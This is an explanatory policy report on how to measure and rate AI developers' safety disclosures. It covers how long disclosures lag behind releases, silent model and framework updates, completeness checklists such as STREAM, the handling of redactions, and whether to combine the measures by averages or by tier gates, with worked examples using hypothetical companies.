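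The six-month refresh is meant to catch changes that the company has not noticed or doesn't consider important. It does not apply if the model's capabilities and tendencies have stayed the same, if the company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the code's exemption for similarly safe models applies. Under the code, independent evaluators also get access to models already on the market, and a company's rules on disclosing vulnerabilities may not normally delay the evaluators' publications by more than 30 business days.

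Some developers have accepted a release-day deadline in principle. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require a system card when a company deploys a new model or adds a "substantial and new capability" to an existing one. This is narrower than California's rule in at least one respect, because weakening a model's safety filter would not add a capability. The proposal also includes a right to cure, which would give a company 30 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. If that covered late system cards, a company could publish one three weeks after release without penalty. That may be reasonable in a law with fines, but a lag measure should still record the three-week delay.

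### How a prompt report goes out of date

A developer can change a product substantially without renaming it. It might retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt, replace the filter that blocks dangerous requests, or send some questions to a cheaper model. After any of these changes, a refusal rate that was correct on release day could be wrong. A scorer could in principle measure an update lag in the same way as a release lag, by counting the days from the change to the revised report, but outsiders often don't know that anything has changed.

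Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, studied how well outsiders can follow such changes. They call an update silent if it materially affects the behavior users see and the company does not disclose it. In August 2026 they published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which has 29 questions and covers nine companies that offer their models through an API, the interface that lets other companies' software use a model. The nine are AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The questions include whether each version has a fixed name, whether the company logs changes in behavior, and whether its safety evaluations identify the version tested.

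The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4 percent. OpenAI had the most points, 23, although Cohere earned a slightly larger share of the points that applied to it. Meta had the fewest points, 8.

For a label, the answers to a few individual questions matter more than the totals. All nine companies offer versioned or dated model names through their APIs, and seven publish numerical safety results. But none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one the company evaluated, so customers can't tell whether any published safety results apply to the product they use.

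OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". A business using the API can select a dated version, such as the one from August 7, 2025, but the card doesn't identify which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closest to linking results to a specific version. It gives its recent models fixed names, and its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that it ran the evaluations on the final released version. However, some of the card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers also have to trust that the name Anthropic's API returns belongs to the model they are getting.

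Developers deliberately reuse some model names from one version to the next. If a business wrote "deepseek-chat" into its software in May 2024, DeepSeek would have updated the model behind that name through ten documented releases over the next nineteen months. The business would have received each improvement without rewriting anything, but a safety report on the May 2024 model would soon have described a model the business no longer used. DeepSeek does record the changes, but only two of the nine companies publish a central list that matches these names to dated versions.

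Chatbot users get even less information. None of the seven companies that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated version the chatbot is using. Eight of the nine companies keep public release notes, but these mostly cover new models and prices, and only two companies flag changes that matter for safety. Abraham and Bucknall write that four companies describe changes in the behavior of existing versions, but they give three in the score beside that text.

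Companies could use existing technology to show when a model has changed. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from the model's files that changes if the files do. An evaluator who notes the hash can later check that Replicate is still serving exactly the same model. Without a hash, outsiders would have to test models repeatedly to look for changes, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover such testing.

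A single rater did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but nobody independently rescored the companies, so there is no estimate of how often two raters would agree. Meta's API was also partly closed to the public during the study. A more basic limit is that the Scorecard covers the means of detecting silent updates rather than the updates themselves. A developer that altered its models every week but kept good public records could therefore score higher than one that never altered them.

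Abraham and Bucknall also suggest measuring the coverage gap, the proportion of deployed versions that have no entry in the company's change log. This would come closer to counting the changes. They have not calculated it, because that would require monitoring the companies' APIs and change logs continuously for a long period.

They also propose clearer rules for when a company must update the public. A large gain in capability or a large shift in what the model refuses would require a full re-evaluation. If the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts drifted past a threshold, the company would have to update its documentation. If the company changed a component such as the system prompt or the safety filter, it would have to log a disclosure within a set time.

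Rules like these would give a scorer a definite date to count from, which the phrase "substantially modified" does not. However, the proposal's thresholds are only illustrations, and a company could learn to keep its model's answers steady on the known prompts while its behavior changed on others. Rotating the prompts, or letting trusted outsiders use secret ones, would make this harder.

### Quiet changes to safety frameworks

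Safety frameworks change too, and here outsiders can usually compare the old text with the new. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) did this for twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. It traced 710 commitments, meaning statements in which a developer binds itself to a practice, in wording as firm as "must" or as weak as "may".

Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a change log or blog post. A change counted as announced if a reader would learn from that account that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It counted as partially announced if the account named the commitment or its general type but not how it had changed, and as silent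 if the account did not identify it.

This gives two versions of what Zhu calls the silent revision rate:

- strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 2.2 to 3.0 contained 86 material changes. Zhu classed 28 as announced, 31 as partially announced and 27 as silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 58 out of 86, or 67 percent. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 27 out of 86, or 31 percent.

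Companies gave some account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs, which contained 392 material changes in total. The strict rate was 64 percent and the lenient rate 30 percent. The rates differ because some companies described changes only in general terms, for instance by reporting that they had made their safeguard requirements less prescriptive without listing the requirements. A reader would know roughly where to look, but would have to compare the two documents to find out what the company had dropped.

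The other four pairs all came from xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Zhu leaves them out of the rate because there was nothing to check the changes against. Doing the same in a label would be a mistake, because a company could then avoid a bad score by explaining nothing. If all 88 material changes in those four pairs counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to about 71 percent and the lenient rate to about 43 percent.

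Companies were also less open about changes that loosened their commitments. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Weakenings here include commitments that the company removed or moved to another document. The pattern appeared in seven of the eight pairs. Google DeepMind, for instance, once defined a threshold for AI-driven research partly with the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress. The later version refers only to a substantial acceleration over historical rates, but the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

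Across all twelve pairs, three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, so it does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

The difference between 70 and 52 percent is less certain than Zhu's test suggests. In that test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time, but this assumes that each change is independent. Changes within one revision are not independent, because the same people usually write up all of them. Zhu makes this point about another comparison in the study, and it applies here too. The pattern also cannot show that anyone meant to conceal anything, since the staff who write announcements may be more interested in what they have added.

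The coding is a bigger concern. Claude models did the initial coding and the later checks, and the author, who had designed the codebook, decided the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic makes Claude, and 165 of the 392 changes behind the main rates came from two Anthropic revisions. The strict rates for those revisions were 56 and 67 percent, which show no obvious sign of favoritism, but a study with human coders would be more persuasive.

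When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 changes and commitments, they largely agreed with the final codes on which changes were material. They often disagreed about which were announced and which only partially announced, and their agreement fell below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. On the simpler question of whether a change was silent or the account at least pointed to it, they matched the final codes 94 percent of the time. The lenient rate is therefore safer for a label to use.

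The rate also depends on what counts as one change. If a company rewrites a section containing six commitments and announces only that it has revised the section, a scorer could record one change or six. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. Whoever designs a label would need to choose the unit in advance.

SB 53 does little about this problem, because a company can write the required justification in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes also requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. A redline, which is a copy of the document with every edit marked, would do much of this automatically, and Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions. In the redlined revision that Zhu examined closely, the redline showed all five material changes, while the written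 summaries omitted two of them on the strict measure. However, a redline does not show which edits matter, so a reader could still miss an important one among punctuation corrections.

A scorer should keep its own copies of frameworks too. Zhu found nine cases in which a company changed the text of a file but kept the same web address or version number. Two of these changes were material.

### Would a strict clock produce thin reports?

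Since SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail, a developer that has to publish on release day could meet the deadline with two pages and have a shorter lag than a competitor that took two more weeks to explain its tests properly. A delay can also have good reasons. The most useful tests are on the version the company releases, which it may finish only days beforehand, and outside evaluators may need even longer.

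The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card came out late and still wasn't a good report. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome" when it appeared. Gülen also reported that experts found key safety details missing. One case cannot show that extra time never helps, but a scorer should not assume that a report is late because it is thorough.

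A company could instead publish twice. On release day it would publish a short report with its main results, its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and a list of unfinished tests. A full report would follow by a date given in the short one. The EU's interim report works similarly but goes to the AI Office, not the public. A scorer would record a lag for each document, to distinguish a company with a prompt summary and a slow full report from one that published everything at once.

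The second date has to be specific. In April 2025, Google promised that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon" but gave no date, so nobody could have said when it became late. A company should also leave the short report online after the full one appears. Otherwise it could correct an early claim that turned out to be wrong without readers ever knowing it had made the claim.

Publishing in two stages suits models that run on the company's own computers better than open models, whose weights people can download. If the full report reveals a serious problem, the company can restrict access to a model it runs itself or withdraw it, but it can't do that once people have downloaded the weights. The case for requiring the full report on release day is therefore stronger for open models.

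Frequent deadlines after release can also take time away from testing, because the people who write the reports may be the same people who run the tests. A developer whose model hasn't changed in six months gains little by describing it again, and the EU code sensibly exempts developers in that position. For a label, a dated statement that nothing material has changed would be enough, provided the company keeps version records that would let someone check this.

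## How can the completeness of a safety disclosure be measured?

A scorer can measure completeness by listing the items a good report would contain and calculating the share that are present. The score depends heavily on how strictly the scorer judges whether an item is present and how much weight each item gets.

### From a checklist to a percentage

Suppose a scorer applies a four-item checklist to the one-page report by Corrie, the hypothetical company with strong safeguards and little documentation.

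| Item | Weight | What Corrie published | Credit | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of tests for help with weapons | 4 | A mention, without figures | 0.5 | 2 |
| How testers tried to get past the safeguards | 3 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Version of the model tested | 2 | A full answer | 1 | 2 |
| Safeguards that still work after users download the model | 2 | Not applicable, because nobody can download it | None | None |

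The scorer multiplies each item's weight by the credit earned, adds up the results and divides by the total weight of the items that apply:

- completeness = sum of (weight × credit) ÷ sum of applicable weights

Corrie gets 4 points out of 9, or 44 percent. If the scorer gave full credit for a bare mention, the score would be 67 percent. If the inapplicable item counted as a zero, the score would be 36 percent.

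Leaving inapplicable items out of the total can change the result. *AGENT-O* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI agents in healthcare, scored 279 papers and found that the questions about how a system runs did not apply to 19 of them. Of the other 260, 220 (84.6 percent) gave a partial answer or none. With the 19 papers left in the total, the figure would have been 78.9 percent. Removing inapplicable items is fairer, but the scorer should decide what applies, because a company could otherwise raise its score by declaring its gaps irrelevant.

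Some schemes weight all fields equally, such as *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting AI test results that takes a plain average over 28 fields. A trivial field then counts as much as a vital one. Giving vital fields more weight helps, but a company can still make up for a serious omission with several minor disclosures. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), which examined the records that accompany shared models, used a scoring tool that also penalizes critical gaps. The tool cuts the total by 10 percent if two or three critical fields are missing and by 20 percent if four or more are, so a record with 90 points and four critical gaps would end up with 72.

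### Mentioned or explained

A disclosure can mention a subject without giving readers anything they could check, as when a developer writes that it "tested extensively for biological risks". Readers would have something to check if the developer instead wrote that outside testers got past its safeguards in 31 of 50 attempts and described what the testers tried.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90 percent of the cards covered the model's architecture, usually in detail. About 65 percent covered safety evaluation, but many of these did so only in general terms. A scorer who only checked for a safety heading would have thought their developers disclosed much more about safety than they did.

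Scorers can make this judgment less subjective by breaking an item into parts. In *Evaluation Cards*, a field with four parts earns half a point if two are filled in. Someone still has to decide whether each part contains anything useful. *Evaluation Cards* also measures completeness and reproducibility separately, because a report can include everything needed to rerun a test but omit, for instance, what the developer concluded from it.

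### Fifty models for three dollars

Mamirov and colleagues then built an automated scorer. Their checklist, from December 2025, has 8 sections. The text gives the number of subsections as 23, but the published table of weights lists 36. Safety evaluation accounts for 25 percent of the score and critical risk, which includes weapons and cyberattacks, for 20 percent. Basic details about the model and information about its data account for 15 percent each, intended use for 10, inputs and outputs for 6, technical implementation for 5 and risk mitigation for 4.

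For each subsection, the software searches the web for relevant model cards, reports, blog posts and code pages. Three language models then independently label the disclosure in these sources "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the software uses the majority label. An automated scorer has to interpret the text because developers' headings vary widely. In the Hugging Face cards, information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different section names.

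Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. At that price, the organization running a label could rescore every developer each week and pick up new disclosures within days. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 percent, while most providers scored below 60 percent. Each item is worth 4 points per model, or 200 points across all 50. The models lost the most points on deceptive behavior (148, or 74 percent), hallucinations (124, or 62 percent) and child safety (116, or 58 percent).

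The weights produce some odd results. The findings of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, count for 1 percent of the score, the same as naming the organization that built the model. A developer could leave out the whole critical risk section and still score 80 percent, the same as the leading developers.

A larger problem is that Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers. They call the system validated because it worked on many kinds of models, from image systems to closed commercial products. This shows that it can process varied documents, but not that a careful reader would choose the same labels. Agreement among the three language models is weak evidence of accuracy, because all three use the same search results. If the search misses a report, all three will probably mark the information as absent.

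They also don't explain how many points a "mentioned" label earns. A developer that mentions everything and explains nothing would get 50 percent if the label earns half the points, but 25 percent if it earns a quarter. They give no rule for when the three models choose three different labels.

The result for xAI shows why a human check would help. The company tied for last in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has far more questions about data and business practices, but scored among the highest here. The different checklists or lenient scoring could explain this. Two people could rescore a random sample of a few hundred labels in about a week. The published scores would be much easier to trust if the label's operator reported how often these people agreed with the software.

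### What a full account of one test contains

The Atlas gives each developer one label for a whole subject, such as cyber risk. STREAM, a reporting standard, covers individual tests in much more detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). The standard applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, for chemical and biological capabilities. It doesn't fully cover red teaming or experiments that measure how much a model helps people, so a label would need more checklists for those and for other risks.

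STREAM has 28 criteria, each with a written minimum. For each criterion, a report gets half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point if it also supplies all or most of the further details. No more than 23 criteria normally apply to one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.

Suppose Halden, the hypothetical company with the candid system card, tests whether its model can solve problems in a virology laboratory. A full account would first describe the threat that worries Halden, such as a small group with undergraduate science degrees trying to make a known pathogen. It would then explain why laboratory questions are a reasonable stand-in for that work, what score would indicate danger or rule it out, and whether Halden chose that score before running the test. It would also include a sample question with the hazardous parts blacked out.

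Readers also need to know how many questions the test had, what the answer format was, who wrote the answer key, and how people or software graded the answers. The format alone can change the conclusion. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models o3 and o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models the harder version it recommends, which requires finding every correct answer. According to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, o3 scored 44 percent on that version and o1 scored 35. OpenAI's readers would have seen no progress from o1 to o3, although o3 did considerably better on the harder version.

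Halden would then describe how it drew out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. The description would cover the exact version tested, the prompts, the tools the model could use, and the time and number of attempts allowed. Halden must also state whether the safeguards were on, because a model that refuses to answer gets a low score but may still give correct answers to someone who gets around the refusals. The results should include a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs.

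A human baseline makes the score easier to interpret. Halden would state how many experts took the test, what qualifications they had, how much time they got and whether they could use the internet. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other sources, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They noted that on one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version of the test than the model had.

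Finally, Halden would explain how it used the results to reach a decision. It would state its conclusion, how much each test contributed to it, what evidence would have changed that conclusion and whether any staff disagreed. It would also disclose how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether it expects its models to reach a danger threshold soon.

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess three reports from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. OpenAI's report on o3 met at least the minimum on 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. These counts include partial answers, so 11 of 20 could mean from 5.5 to 11 points on STREAM's point system, or 28 to 55 percent.

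All three reports failed the same seven criteria. They gave no sample questions, no full description of elicitation and no concrete account of what evidence would have overturned their conclusions. The reports are old now, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving, so current reports may do better.

Two people independently scored most of the tests and resolved disagreements with a third person, usually by consensus. They also invited the companies to object. Even with STREAM's detailed instructions, they thought some subjective judgment was unavoidable and that other reasonable scorers could disagree.

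McCaslin and colleagues consider a report inadequate for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. This strict standard avoids a weakness of percentage scores, which can be high even when a report omits something essential. For example, a report could meet 19 of 20 criteria but not say whether the safeguards were on, leaving readers unable to interpret the result.

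A report can also score highly despite two kinds of omission. STREAM grades the tests included in a report, so a company that ran ten tests and fully described only the three most reassuring could score well. A company that changed a standard test without disclosing it might also lose no points, since the scorer would not know there was a change to explain. A label could address the first problem by requiring companies to list every test they ran, although only someone with inside access could confirm that the list was complete.

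### Scoring a passage from a 2026 system card

In the summary of its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concludes that the model has capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones. It judges that the model poses no more risk of this kind than an earlier model, Mythos 5, and applies the same ASL-3 protections it applied to Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how this passage scores on five of STREAM's criteria.

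| Criterion | What the passage contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The threat and the capability tested | Known weapons, but no type of attacker and no test | 0 |
| Exact version tested | Nothing | 0 |
| A comparison that helps readers interpret the results | A comparison of risk with Mythos 5, but no results | 0 |
| Conclusion about risk and its effect on decisions | Both, but no link to particular tests | 0.5 |
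| Evidence that would have changed the conclusion | Nothing | 0 |

The passage scores half a point out of 5, or 10 percent. A more generous scorer might give another half point for the comparison with Mythos 5, which would double the score. STREAM accepts a comparison with a stronger model in place of a human baseline, but only for models not at the frontier.

This score covers only the summary. STREAM gives credit for information anywhere in the same document, so a scorer would have to read the full accounts of the tests before grading the system card. But a busy reader may read only the summary, which explains what Anthropic decided but not why.

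A summary can include more without becoming much longer. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the model could meaningfully help "someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon. This covers both who the attacker might be and what they might make. It probably still doesn't meet the minimum for the first criterion because it doesn't connect the threat to a test, but scorers could reasonably disagree.

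### How should a scorer treat redactions?

Some of this information would be dangerous to publish. A complete virology question might teach a reader something harmful, and a full account of how testers defeated the safeguards could help someone else defeat them. Suppose 20 items apply to Halden's report, and Halden publishes 12, withholds 5 for security reasons and leaves out 3 without explanation.

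| Rule for withheld items | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as missing | 12 ÷ 20 | 60 percent |
| Leave them out of the total | 12 ÷ 15 | 80 percent |
| Give credit if an independent party vouches for them | 17 ÷ 20 | 85 percent |

The first rule penalizes Halden for being careful. The second rewards withholding, which would give a company with weak answers a reason to call them sensitive. STREAM uses the third rule, which requires the developer to confirm in the report that it gave the specific details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and to include that party's statement about them. Without the statement, the items receive no credit and Halden stays at 60 percent.

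Full credit for a good attestation seems fair. But if 60 percent of the information is public and an outside reviewer alone has seen another 25 percent, readers could take a combined score of 85 percent to mean that the public can read that much. Printing both figures would be clearer. An attestation that explains what an institute examined and found should earn more credit than a one-line statement that it "reviewed the methods."

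Companies and outside scorers may also disagree about what is too sensitive to publish. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several frontier developers, would restrict fully specified threat models and detailed elicitation methods to trusted experts. The forum acknowledges that many experts want the elicitation methods published, but found no consensus. STREAM's criteria include a public description of the threat and, for full credit, a detailed account of elicitation. Under STREAM's attestation rule, a company could follow the forum's advice without losing points.

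The two agree on sample questions. The forum recommends including one in every benchmark report, with any hazardous details removed, so a company that omits even a redacted question will find it harder to cite security as the reason.

The Frontier Model Forum also suggests that when a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish only general information, such as the overall level of risk. This may be sensible, but a company's public score could then fall just as its models become more dangerous. Readers might mistake this caution for secrecy, which is another reason to show the attested share separately.

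Developers sometimes omit results for reasons other than security. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model specialized in biology, leaves out evaluation results for capabilities outside biology because OpenAI considers them comparable to those of GPT-5.5, from which it trained the new model. Repeating every result would make the card longer and might not tell readers much. But further training can change a model in unexpected ways, and without the results, readers have to rely on OpenAI's judgment that this did not happen.

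STREAM would give no credit for results that appear only in another document, because readers should not have to assemble the evidence themselves. The Atlas looks for information wherever the company has published it. A label could follow STREAM but accept a reference to an earlier card if the developer identifies the exact results and provides at least a few new ones to show that the models still match.

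### Claims that nobody outside can check

Attestation solves the problem only when a developer is willing to show its evidence to someone. For the remaining cases, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) proposes limiting what the developer may conclude. It proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, sort safety claims into three tiers, which describe access to evidence rather than the quality of a company. NeurIPS has not adopted the proposal.

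| Disclosure tier | Who can see the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with enough material to rerun the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved independent auditors | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside, because even confidential review is not feasible | Background information only |

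Authors would list each safety claim in a paper, choose a tier for it and justify the choice. They would also have to state which model version they tested and under what conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the main rule for the restricted tier "right-scaling", or reducing a claim to what the available evidence can support.

The hypothetical company Brightwater falsely reported 3 successful attacks in 50. If it published the testers' logs, anyone could find the 28 successful attacks it left out, and if it showed the logs only to a panel, the panel could find them. If it showed them to nobody, it could still write that its staff had tested the safeguards, but under right-scaling it could not use the result to argue that the model was safe enough to release. The false figure might then go undetected, but it would matter much less.

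The proposal would suit a label well with one change. A conference can reject a paper, but a scorer can't edit a system card, so the scorer could instead mark each major safety claim as public, controlled or restricted, and give no credit to a release decision that depends on restricted evidence. The proposal doesn't give the tiers numerical weights, so the label's designers would have to choose their own or, better, report the tier next to the completeness score. A single number would hide cases where a company describes a test in full but doesn't let anyone see the underlying evidence.

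Companies would have reasons to choose the wrong tier, and could do so by claiming, for instance, that ordinary test questions are too dangerous to publish. Under the proposal, reviewers could challenge the choice, and the conference could reject a paper whose authors had claimed the controlled tier in bad faith. Confidential review would also be slow to set up. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a panel of five to seven people for the most sensitive claims, and a pilot of no more than five papers per conference cycle. They acknowledge that qualified reviewers are scarce and that some have ties to the companies they would review. A label covering a dozen developers, each with several releases a year, would require far more capacity, so confidential review might have to be limited to the claims that matter most for release.

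### Why not count pages?

Page count is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but much of the extra length in a longer system card may have nothing to do with the risk a reader is interested in. The results of the biological tests begin on page 171 of an Anthropic system card from February 2026 and on page 122 of an earlier one. The first test in that section, on long virology tasks, takes up about two pages in the newer card and one in the older. Chemical risks get less than a page in both. The newer card has more about some tests, but a reader could not tell this from the 49 extra pages before the biological results.

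Many of the most useful details are short. Halden could state in two sentences the number of questions, the model version and whether the safeguards were on. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. Their template for a whole report is three pages long. Reed and colleagues noted that developers could fill some of the gaps by copying basic facts, such as the number of questions or the experts' scores, from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

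## How should the measures be combined into tiers?

A scorer can turn a lag and a completeness percentage into a tier by averaging them, or by setting minimum conditions, called gates, for each tier. The same companies can rank differently under the two methods, so a label's designers have to decide what they want to reward before they choose one. The published proposals closest to such a label mostly leave this step out.

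### What the existing proposals specify

A contributor to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues for a standardized rating system modeled on the American film industry's age ratings. Developers could voluntarily submit a model for a third party to evaluate against public criteria. The suggested categories include "child-safe", "mental-health appropriate" and "financial-advisory". These describe what a product is suitable for and don't rank products from better to worse. The contributor proposes no tiers or thresholds and says the best way to develop the ratings is an open question.

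The proposal is more specific about who would run the ratings. An independent body of experts or an industry coalition would create them, and a council of developers, state regulators, consumer advocates and academics would govern the scheme. State attorneys general could pursue companies that falsified a rating. But a company that expected a poor rating could decline to take part. Outside scoring avoids this problem because the scorer needs only public documents.

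A proposal from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, has no grades at all. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, would require the developers of base models to publish a short fact sheet with each new model. It could give:

- the date at which the model's training data ends
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the location of the company's headquarters
- links to the terms of service
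- results on well-established benchmarks.

The firm invests in AI startups, so it has a financial interest in keeping disclosure rules cheap for them. The sheet would be cheap to produce, and a customer might well want to know when a model's training data ends. But the sheet omits the results of attacks on the model's safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. Halden, Brightwater and Corrie, the three hypothetical companies, could all fill it in completely. California already requires disclosure of some of the same facts.

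Perault also argues that American courts usually let the government compel commercial disclosures only if they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. A law that made a developer display a low grade it disputed might fail that test. A regulator or nonprofit could probably avoid the problem by publishing the grade itself, since the developer would not have to say anything.

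Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, propose tiers, but for independent certification of AI systems in use. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many responsible organizations already produce, and higher tiers would require stronger evidence that a system benefits people. They don't specify the number of tiers or their thresholds. One of their models is LEED, a four-level rating for green buildings, in which a building can offset weakness in one area with strength in another. They also compared ten existing ways of governing AI and rated only one, Switzerland's Digital Trust Label, as strong at giving the market a usable signal.

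*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades how AI systems behave in tests on a five-tier scale from Poor to Excellent. A system earns Excellent if no more than 0.1 percent of its responses are unsafe, and Very Good if its rate of unsafe responses is at most half that of a reference system. A developer could therefore, in principle, earn the top grade without publishing any safety information of its own.

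None of these proposals, then, contains a rule for sorting developers by how promptly and fully they disclose.

### Three invented developers

The following example is invented, including the formula and the thresholds. It converts lag into a timeliness score, T, which falls from 1 to 0 over 30 days:

- T = max(0, 1 − lag in days ÷ 30)

Completeness, C, also runs from 0 to 1. Developer A publishes a thin report on release day. B publishes a thorough one three weeks late. D publishes a fairly full report on release day but leaves out the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities. (There is no developer C, to avoid confusion with completeness.)

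| Developer | Lag | T | C | Score with equal weights | Score with 20% on T, 80% on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 days | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.64 |
| B | 21 days | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| D | 0 days | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

With equal weights, B scores 0.60 (half of 0.30 plus half of 0.90), well below A. If timeliness gets 20 percent of the weight, B scores 0.78 (0.06 plus 0.72), above A.

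The weights determine how much a delay lowers a company's score. When they are equal, each day of delay lowers it as much as losing 3.3 percentage points of completeness, so B's 21-day delay is equivalent to losing 70 points. When timeliness counts for 20 percent, the same delay is equivalent to losing only 17.5 points. A and B tie when timeliness has exactly a third of the weight, and A ranks higher when it has more. Better measurement can't settle which weight to use, because the choice depends on how much harm the designers think a three-week wait does. A customer who signs a contract on release day may prefer A's thin report, while an auditor who starts work a month later would rather have B's.

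Sherman and Eisenberg (2023) faced a similar difficulty in *AI Risk Profiles*, which proposes an ungraded template for describing the risks of AI products. Counting the risks that apply to a product gives a remote risk the same weight as an immediate one, but scoring them requires subjective weights. Sherman and Eisenberg settled for a table that shows which of nine kinds of risk apply and whether the developer has done anything about each, and hoped that a later method would apply subjective weights openly. A label's operator could do this by publishing its weights and letting readers change them on its website.

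Changing the weights does little to lower D's rank, since D comes first whenever timeliness has more than 12.5 percent of the weight. Yet D's report leaves out the dangerous-capability results, which may be the most important part. D may have a good reason for this. As Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out, a company that documents its weaknesses shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where to find them. But when the measures are averaged, the omission has little effect on D's score, because D loses only 20 points of completeness for everything missing from its report, including those results.

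An average can also reward a company for publishing almost nothing. With equal weights, a company that published only a title on release day would score 0.50, not far below B. Multiplying T by C would reduce that score to zero, but it would also give zero to a complete report published 30 days late, and D would still rank first.

### How gates change the result

Suppose the label instead uses these gates:

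| Tier | Maximum lag | Minimum C | Core items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 days | 0.75 | All present |
| 2 | 30 days | 0.50 | All present |
| 3 | Any | Any | Any |

A is in Tier 2 because it is prompt but not complete enough for Tier 1. B is also in Tier 2 because it is complete but late. D falls from first place to Tier 3 because it omitted its dangerous-capability results, which would have put it in Tier 1.

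Gates suit safety information better than averages because they reward companies for having no serious gaps. With an average, a company can raise its overall score in whatever way is easiest, such as by writing a long section on energy use, which doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a model can assist with a biological weapon.

Gates also have drawbacks. A and B now look the same, although their reports would be useful to different readers. A company with a completeness score of 0.74 misses Tier 1 and one with 0.75 gets in, even though two scorers could easily disagree by 0.01. Gates can also weaken the incentive to publish quickly. Once B misses release day, it can't reach Tier 1 with that model, and it gains nothing by publishing on day 5 instead of day 29. Printing the two measurements under the tier, as in "Tier 2, 21 days late, 90 percent complete", would help with all of these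 problems and still be short enough for a label.

The list of core items has to be short, or nearly every developer will end up in Tier 3. It might include the dangerous-capability results, the version tested, whether the safeguards were on, and the reasons for releasing the model. Each item needs a written minimum standard, as in STREAM, or D could reach Tier 1 by adding one vague sentence about its tests.

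The World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, already uses gates to rate countries. Its report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of advanced AI. It gives each country a tier from S, the highest, to D on each of 22 indicators. The tiers depend on which conditions a country meets, "rather than counts, weights or sums".

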